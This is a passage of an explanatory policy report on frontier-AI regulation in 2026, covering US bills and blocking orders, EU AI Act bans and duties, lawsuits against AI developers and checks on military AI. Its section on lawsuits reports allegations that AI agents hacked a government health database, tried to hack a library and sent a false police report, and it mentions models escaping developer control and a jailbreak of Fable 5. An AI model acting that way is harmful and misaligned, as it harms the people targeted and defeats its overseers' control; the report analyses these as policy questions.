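The word "imminent" limits the Secretary's power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the catastrophe itself can be further off. If a model had a 1-in-200 chance of helping someone build a biological weapon in the next five years, that risk would arguably be present today, even if no attack was close. A court might read the phrase more strictly, because Congress presumably meant the word "imminent" to have some effect.

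### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a confidential draft bill based on its framework, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and several penalties left blank. The text does not name Anthropic, but a spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

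The government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm at the level set in SB 53, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Outside evaluators would examine the models every 180 days and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

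The FRONTIER Act's 45 days begin when the Secretary issues an order, while those in Anthropic's draft begin only after the government has won in court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

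Suppose an evaluator reports a 5 per cent chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen that kills a million people. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths. A judge who took "imminent" to mean "likely to happen soon" could still refuse the order, because there is a 95 per cent chance that the release won't happen. The judge would also have seen precise figures for the developer's lost revenue, while the government's estimate rested on the opinion of a few specialists. Any court would face part of this problem, but the instruction not to defer to specialists makes it worse.

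The draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework in other ways. The framework recommended published standards for evaluators and raised the possibility of licences and ratings, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The framework also gave an agency a role in keeping the rules current, while the draft did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model and automated research.

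*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and answers a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that some offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He compared the court's role with the way the government already handles urgent dangers in workplaces, and argued that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He also accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

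Mowshowitz replies that an unsafe workplace is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. The choice between the two positions depends largely on which error is worse. If wrongly suspending a model costs a company $1 billion and wrongly delaying a suspension could kill a million people, even a fairly unreliable agency should probably act first. That changes if officials start to suspend models for reasons unrelated to safety.

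Cimino promised to revise the clauses on state law and said it was probably time to reconsider the casualty threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Cimino called the wording on state law "not precise enough". Amodei went further in December, saying that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would support compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models on safety grounds, as 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports. These commitments are stronger than those in the October draft, but there is not yet a new text to compare with it.

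| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who may stop it | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | National Security Agency and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | The scheme is voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, plus outside assessors | Nobody except the developer | CAISI can only recommend safeguards |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, or a court at its request | The agency needs one of four listed violations |
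| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A licensed verifier, for very large developers | The Secretary of Commerce | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days, and a court can review final ones |
| Anthropic's draft bill, September 2026 | A registered evaluator | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | Commerce must prove its case without deference |

### How officials could abuse the power

An official who can block a model could also use the threat of blocking it to win concessions from its developer. If a model earns $20 million a day, a 45-day suspension would cost the developer $900 million. To avoid that, the developer might drop its objections to a military contract or make its chatbot kinder to the president. Courts would have nothing to review, because the official would never have issued an order. An official could also suspend one company's model and leave a friend's equally dangerous model on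 sale.

Anthropic's framework lists three kinds of safeguard. An agency might have to go to court for any remedy. It might be allowed to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. It would also have to treat models of equal ability alike and give developers a quick way to challenge its decisions. The FRONTIER Act adds written reasons, publication of final orders and notice to Congress within three days of any order. Equal treatment is probably the most useful protection against favouritism, because a company can point to a rival's model that passed the same tests. None of the safeguards does much to prevent an official from threatening a company in private, though the threat is less effective if the official would later have to justify the order in public.

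The case for these safeguards became less hypothetical on 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order rejected compulsory licensing. The government used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic turned off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

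According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It argued that no company can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that requiring every company to withdraw models over such narrow problems would halt nearly all new releases.

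Anthropic had an interest in presenting the jailbreak as trivial, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Even so, the episode is a fair example of what the safeguards are for. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have had to name the danger, state the basis for its order, describe any fix that would end the order, and offer a hearing. Anthropic could also have asked why similar models from other companies stayed online.

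The FRONTIER Act tries to stop officials from going around this process. Its emergency orders would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different reason. If the June letter had said that foreigners should not have advanced American technology, the government could argue that the rule did not apply, and a judge would have to decide whether that was the real reason. Congress could close the gap by forbidding all export controls on models, but the government could then no longer use them to keep a model from a foreign army.

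Anthropic's draft similarly included a clause barring other federal agencies from suspending a model. But Cimino wrote that the blocking power "doesn't replace" export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the draft would have made it harder for Commerce to block a dangerous model in court, while leaving the government free to send another letter like the one in June.

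### Which state laws would fall

The FRONTIER Act would strengthen federal rules and take some powers from the states. It would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, related outside audits, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws are exempt.

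For the first two areas, the definition of catastrophe decides which state laws survive. A state could not make a developer publish tests of whether its models help people make nerve agents, because those tests concern catastrophic risk. It could probably make the same developer publish tests for racial bias, because discrimination does not meet the definition. Because the definition includes a casualty figure, a state law about dangers that could kill 51 people would not survive, but one about dangers that could kill 40 might, even if it required the same tests.

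The wording on incident reporting is broader than the heading "Frontier AI" suggests. It covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a "material failure of a safety mitigation", and that phrase does not mention catastrophe. It also applies to developers of any size. Suppose a state required the developer of a companion chatbot to report every case in which its safeguards failed and a user attempted suicide. The developer could argue that federal law displaced the duty if the user was 40 years old, but if the user was 15, the state could rely on the bill's exception for laws that protect minors. The sponsors probably did not intend this distinction, and adding the word "catastrophic" to the clause would remove it.

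The broad exception for minors would let states regulate sexual content, content that encourages self-harm, age checks and parental controls, even through laws written only for AI. The narrower exception for consumer protection would let states apply consumer, privacy and civil rights laws to businesses that use AI, as long as the states did not tell developers how to train, test or release models. General laws that do not single out AI developers would also stay in force, so California could still sue OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law.

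The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would also let states keep their general laws against fraud and their general protections for children and consumers, but would stop them from regulating how companies develop AI. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would protect only laws that apply to everyone. Both would allow a ban on child abuse images that applies to every technology. A law on age checks for chatbots would be safe under the FRONTIER Act but harder to defend under the framework.

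Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state law only if it adopted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Even then, state claims for damages would survive, and courts would resolve doubtful cases in favour of the states. OpenAI would have Congress override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" and leave subjects such as youth protection, electricity and education to the states. It calls this "reverse federalism" because the states test the rules before Congress adopts them. The name fits the first stage, but once Congress had acted, a state with a better rule could no longer try it.

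Anthropic's October draft would have overridden much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, and left in place those on children, privacy, consumer protection and companies' use of AI. Hashim reports that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A judge in California's case against OpenAI might therefore have been unable to order the company to turn off a model, even if convinced that it could cause a catastrophe. The judge could presumably still have given that order if the model was defrauding people, because the restriction covered only catastrophic risk.

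In December Amodei said that federal rules should mainly be a floor and not a ceiling. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them 72 hours, the state's shorter deadline would still apply under a floor, while a ceiling would let developers wait 15 days everywhere. A ceiling benefits companies, particularly small developers, by sparing them from following 50 different rules. But the laws in dispute apply mostly to a handful of very rich companies, and the three states have so far chosen similar rules.

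Legislators also bargain over preemption. According to a LawAI commentary, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the three-year preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft could cover all three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no time limit but displaces fewer laws. The bill was still in committee when Anthropic's draft leaked, so SB 53 remained in force and states were free to add to it.

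### What 24 experts expected to work

There is little direct evidence on which of these tools prevents catastrophes, since the laws are new and the catastrophes have not happened. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 experts based in the United States for their judgement of 11 categories of measure. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds (here, three) and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded.

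Participants in the study by Romanosky and colleagues were not very hopeful about any category of measures. They found incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures over the rounds of the study. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on steps that do not need the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

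This is weaker evidence than it first seems against most of the June proposals, which rely on compulsory audits. The participants were judging both how desirable and how feasible each measure was, so a measure that would work well could still score badly because Congress seems unlikely to pass it. They also answered in January and February 2025, before SB 53, Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face. Since then Illinois has enacted compulsory audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for federal ones. These developments weaken the experts' doubts about feasibility more than their doubts about whether a company's auditor will report unwelcome findings to it.

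## Prohibitions, rights and lawsuits that protect individuals

Audits and blocking orders mostly concern developers and governments. Someone who loses a job because of faulty software has no part in them and needs other protections, such as a ban on the software, a warning that it is in use, or a claim for damages.

Suppose Ana, who lives in an EU country, applies for a job at a private delivery company. Its hiring software gives her a low score because she spent 18 months out of work after having a child, and a recruiter rejects her. She then applies to her city for housing benefit. The city's software wrongly flags her claim as suspicious, and an official refuses it. Ana has different rights against the company and the city, and some of them do not apply yet.

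### What Europe bans outright

Ana has to do the least under a ban, because it is meant to keep the software from ever being used on her. The EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025, and amendments in July 2026 added two more. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the full list. The original eight include scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, predicting crime from personality alone, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to work out a person's race, politics or sexual orientation. The police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding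 an abducted child. The last two of the original eight cover AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm.

The city would break the law if it refused Ana's claim because of an unrelated score of her online behaviour. The company could not use software to infer nervousness from her face, at least if a job interview counts as part of the "areas of workplace", a phrase the Act does not define. But scoring a CV or a benefit claim is legal, even when the score is wrong.

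For several of these bans, an authority has to prove only that the practice took place, not that anyone suffered. This makes them easier to enforce than most of the rights Ana has later. It also means legislators have to be confident the practice is nearly always wrong, which is why the list is short.

### The ban on nudification apps

The two new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers "nudification" apps and similar systems, which make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent.

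A provider breaks the law by selling a system that is intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) include filters, training a model to refuse, and detecting abuse. A company with a general image generator can therefore stay within the law even if a user gets past good filters, as long as it responds adequately to misuse that it observes or others report. The ban does not cover cartoons, or edits that leave a person no more exposed than before.

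The ban on *using* these systems is narrower. It applies only to a "deployer" who sets out to make such images, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore seems to fall outside the ban, but may still have committed a crime under national law. The ban still covers the app's provider.

Victims can complain to an authority or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that removing content "after the harm is done" is not nearly enough. This is a good argument for a ban, since removing an image does not make the people who saw it forget it.

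Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but the sites' operators may be anonymous or beyond the reach of European courts. The Commission has therefore also questioned Google, Apple and Meta, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose, about whether their app stores, search engines and social networks lead people to these apps.

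### Checks before the software is used

The AI Act lists hiring, public benefits, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control among its high-risk uses. It allows these uses but imposes duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before selling it. It must also examine the training data for bias. A proper check might have revealed that the hiring software penalises career breaks, which women take more often than men. The Act lets the provider process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, if it cannot find and correct the bias otherwise, but it must delete the data afterwards.

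For these tests, the provider chooses the measures and thresholds, which only have to be "appropriate to the intended purpose". It could therefore choose whichever test its product passes. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to drive lorries, and 500 of the men but only 250 of the women have the necessary licence. A tool that selects exactly the applicants with a licence makes no mistakes, but selects men at twice the rate of women. It passes a test for equal error rates but fails one for equal selection rates.

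The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign people with the competence and authority to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. In its assessment, the city would have to describe how and how often it will use the benefit software, which groups the software may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

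The city has to send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but does not need the authority's approval. A careless assessment could therefore go unnoticed until someone like Ana complains. The delivery company does not have to do an assessment, because the duty covers only private organisations that provide public services, assess people's credit, or use AI to price life and health insurance.

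### The delay to the high-risk duties

None of these checks would be compulsory yet if the company and the city rejected Ana in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to the Act, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and benefits. It postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

According to the recitals, the technical standards, national authorities and inspection bodies were all late, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. That is a fair reason for the delay, because a company cannot easily test its software against an unfinished standard. But in the meantime, people go without the protection of the checks. If a benefit system wrongly stops 2,000 valid claims a year, as in the earlier example, it will stop almost 2,700 over the 16 months. The checks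 would have prevented some of these mistakes, though nobody knows how many.

The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this cut-off date has moved too. A hiring tool sold to private companies in November 2027 and never redesigned could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely, but systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

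### Finding out and asking for another look

Ana cannot challenge the software if she does not know it exists. Her rejection letter from the delivery company may say only that other candidates were stronger. From December 2027, a deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Until then, she depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires companies to disclose fully automated decisions.

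The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects Ana, the deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Ana could argue that the right already covers hiring software because it is on the Act's list. The company could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The text supports both readings, so a court may have to decide.

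Explaining a decision does not oblige anyone to reconsider it. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention, but only if the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. A recruiter formally rejected Ana, so she may not have this right. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Ana could use this ruling if the recruiter confirmed, say, 400 of the software's rejections in an hour, or one every nine seconds. She would first have to find out how the recruiter worked.

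Ana can also complain to the market surveillance authority, as can anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The authority can order a company to correct or withdraw an unlawful system within 15 working days, and can ban the system if the company does not. National equality bodies can obtain the system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the authority to test the software. A complaint could therefore stop the hiring tool from rejecting more women, but it would not get Ana the job.

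### Proving a claim for damages

To get compensation, Ana would normally have to sue, and the AI Act does not set out how she could claim damages for a lost job. She would rely on discrimination law, which requires her to establish facts that suggest discrimination. The employer then has to prove that there was none.

The first step is the harder one, because the employer has the data and a rejected woman knows only that she was rejected. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that an applicant in this position has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may take the employer's silence into account. Without the selection rates for men and women, or help from an equality body, Ana may never get far enough that the employer has to answer.

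Ana's claim may also be too small to pursue. In the earlier example of a biased tool, each rejected woman had a 1 in 9 chance of having been rejected because of the bias. If the job was worth €27,000 to Ana and a court compensated her for the lost chance, she would receive €3,000, which might not cover her legal fees. The 900 rejected women together lost €2.7 million, so a joint claim or a regulator's investigation makes more sense than 900 separate lawsuits.

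European legislators have eased the burden of proof for some other injuries. The new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a case's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the software was defective or caused the damage, as long as the victim shows this is likely. The directive covers death, injury, psychological illness and damaged property, but not a lost job or a refused benefit. A separate proposal would have made it easier to prove causation in AI cases based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

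### The American approach

If Ana lived in the United States, her rights would depend much more on who rejected her and where. The White House memorandum on high-impact AI requires federal agencies to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. Agencies must also offer human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet these conditions must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver. These rules would help Ana if a federal agency refused her benefit, but local housing authorities handle most applications for rent assistance, and the memorandum does not bind them.

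If a private employer rejected her, she could use federal discrimination law. She would have to show that the hiring tool excludes disproportionately many women. The employer would then have to prove that the tool is job-related and necessary, and she could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available. As in Europe, the difficulty is getting the figures. State laws add duties of their own:

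| State law | Main requirement | Who can enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, AI Act | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with impact assessments | Attorney general | Enacted in May 2024, but still not in force in March 2026 |
| Illinois, law on AI in hiring | No discriminatory use of AI, and notice that an employer uses it | State agency and affected people | In force since 1 January 2026 |
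| California, employment regulations | Discrimination law covers automated tools, and employers keep records for four years | State agency and affected people | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots need a procedure for users who mention suicide | People who are injured by a violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, AI companion law | Similar procedure, and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | Attorney general | In force since 5 November 2025 |

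Colorado's law is the broadest of these but took the longest to have any effect. When Curl and Rozenshtein published their survey in March 2026, legislators had postponed the law until at least June. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. The narrower laws on hiring and chatbots have faced fewer obstacles, perhaps because companies can more easily tell how to comply.

How well a law protects individuals depends on who can enforce it as well as what it requires. Under California's SB 243, an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, so a lawyer might take a case even if the injury is hard to value. In New York, the same user would have to rely on the attorney general to act. But an attorney general can demand internal documents before suing, while an individual usually has to sue to get them and may not know enough to sue.

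### Consumer protection and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has no special AI law to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if, for example, a company promises that its chatbot is safe for teenagers when it knows otherwise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

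In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

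The inquiry has a major advantage over lawsuits: the FTC can examine the companies' internal practices without waiting for a victim to sue. But the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order to change the practice, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. Such an order would do more to protect future users than to compensate past ones.

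State attorneys general have used lawsuits over harm to individuals to seek limits on the development of new models. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October over self-harm and violence want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they share human values.

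### Correcting mistakes that have already happened

Rights and lawsuits often expose mistakes, but they tend to do so slowly. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court upheld the authority's harsh approach until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each affected family at least €30,000, but some had already lost their homes.

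Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that somebody found the mistake and the state paid. Complaints also help people who never complain. Suppose the benefit system wrongly stops 2,000 people's claims each year and only 20 of them complain. If 12 of those 20 were born abroad, compared with a fifth of all claimants, an official has good reason to test the system. Correcting it would help all 2,000. This works because the harm recurs, leaves records and is usually small enough for society to survive.

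Another reason to correct flawed software rather than ban it is that the alternative may be worse. Curl and Rozenshtein note that restricting automated decisions could mean returning to human decision-makers, who are slower, more expensive and have their own biases. A ban on hiring software would not have helped Ana if the recruiter also disliked career breaks. Software at least applies the same rule to everyone, so an investigator can run it on a thousand test applications and measure the effect, which nobody can do with a recruiter.

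None of this works for a catastrophe, which may leave nobody able to apply the lesson or pay for the damage. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The plaintiffs want to use an injunction, a consumer protection tool, before any catastrophe happens.

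### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a court order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is also using against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face.

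The law is general enough to cover conduct that no legislature has specifically banned. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs object to five practices: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They argue that this conduct is also a public nuisance. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

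The plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. Their case may depend on this claim, because private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and the risk of dying in a future catastrophe doesn't count as such a loss. They can therefore use consumer law to address a catastrophic risk only if it has already cost them money or property.

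They allege that AI agents have already broken into an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The rest of their evidence is largely the companies' own warnings. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

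The warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw the danger, but a weaker reason for a court to halt their work. Amodei's 25 per cent is an opinion about the whole future of AI, not an estimate of what Anthropic's next model will do. The hacks are more concrete, but courts normally fit an order to the wrong a plaintiff has proved. If a factory leaks chemicals into a river, a judge will usually order it to stop the leak before considering whether to close it. Similarly, the hacks would justify stricter rules for testing AI agents, but not an end to frontier development.

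The plaintiffs answer that the leak cannot be stopped. They allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. If a court accepted this, only an order to halt would work. The case therefore depends on whether the companies can reliably control their systems. Experts disagree about this technical question, and a judge would have to answer it without the staff and classified tests available to a federal agency. An order would also bind only the five defendants, so their competitors in China and elsewhere could continue. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

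Four of the same companies also face a lawsuit that alleges the opposite. In September an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both suits could succeed, because a company that stops under a court order has not made an agreement with its rivals. But companies that agreed to slow down without waiting for a court or a legislature would risk being sued by their customers.

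## Limits on governments and companies that control powerful AI

A lawsuit limits power only if the loser obeys the court. A president with AI-run police and soldiers might not obey, and neither might a company that the government cannot do without. Few of the checks proposed for such cases are law. The most specific proposals for checking governments come from a June 2026 essay by Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI to governments.

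### Weapons that answer to courts

Amodei fears a drone army that would obey unlawful orders, so he wants autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He suggests that judges or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or that developers could train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. A government could combine the two methods.

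Suppose a president sends armed drones to stop the legislature from meeting, and a court orders them to withdraw. Human officers would at least have to think about the order, but drones that obey only the president would ignore it. The court would need an off switch that works without the president's help.

An enemy who got hold of the switch could use it to disarm the country. If an enemy had a 5 per cent chance of compromising any given holder, the risk would be 5 per cent with one judge holding the switch, but about 0.7 per cent with three holders, any two of whom could use it together. Sharing the switch also makes it more likely to work. If each holder has a 20 per cent chance of being unreachable or too frightened to act, the chance of failure falls from 20 per cent with one holder to about 10 per cent with three. These figures assume that the holders are independent, which they might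 not be if the president had appointed all three.

Amodei would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by law enforcement. He accepts that a country may need them against a foreign army, but sees no justification for using them against Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the domestic use of federal troops, but it has exceptions, such as for rebellions, and doesn't cover the police. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule about accountability, since people can see an armed drone over a city. Defining "fully" is difficult, because a police force could put one officer in front of a screen to approve 400 targets an hour and argue that a human was in control.

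Neither proposal is law. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Russia has resisted a binding text, and the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. Even a binding text might do little about the drones outside the legislature, because such rules usually belong to the law of war, which does not cover ordinary policing or riots.

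### Purchased data and unequal advice

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. Police can avoid the warrant by buying similar data from brokers, a gap Amodei wants Congress to close. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in 2024, but the Senate did not.

Government purchases of personal data used to matter less because somebody had to read the data. If an analyst needed ten minutes to work out one person's religion, politics and friends from a year of location records, doing this for 260 million adults would keep more than 21,000 analysts busy for a year. If AI did it for one cent per person, it would cost $2.6 million. A law against these purchases would have to cover conclusions drawn from the data as well as the raw data, or a broker could run the AI itself and sell the government a list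 of likely protesters.

Amodei's remaining proposal is that people whom the government investigates, sues or penalises should have access to AI "at least as capable" as whatever the government may use in that action. Suppose a tax agency's AI searches ten years of a bakery's accounts and drafts a 300-page case in an hour. Without similar AI, the owner's accountant might need two months to answer it, and the owner might settle even though the claim was wrong.

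Amodei suggests basing this right on due process, the Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. The Sixth Amendment applies only to criminal cases, so it would not help the bakery. Even if both sides had equally capable models, the agency could run 1,000 copies and the owner only one. The right would be hard to apply where the government uses a model that is too dangerous to release, for example to prosecute a hacker. A court could let the defendant's lawyer use the model under supervision, or the agency could comply by using a weaker one.

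### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

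On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its model without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first measure would treat Anthropic as a threat to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

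Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, those decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction.

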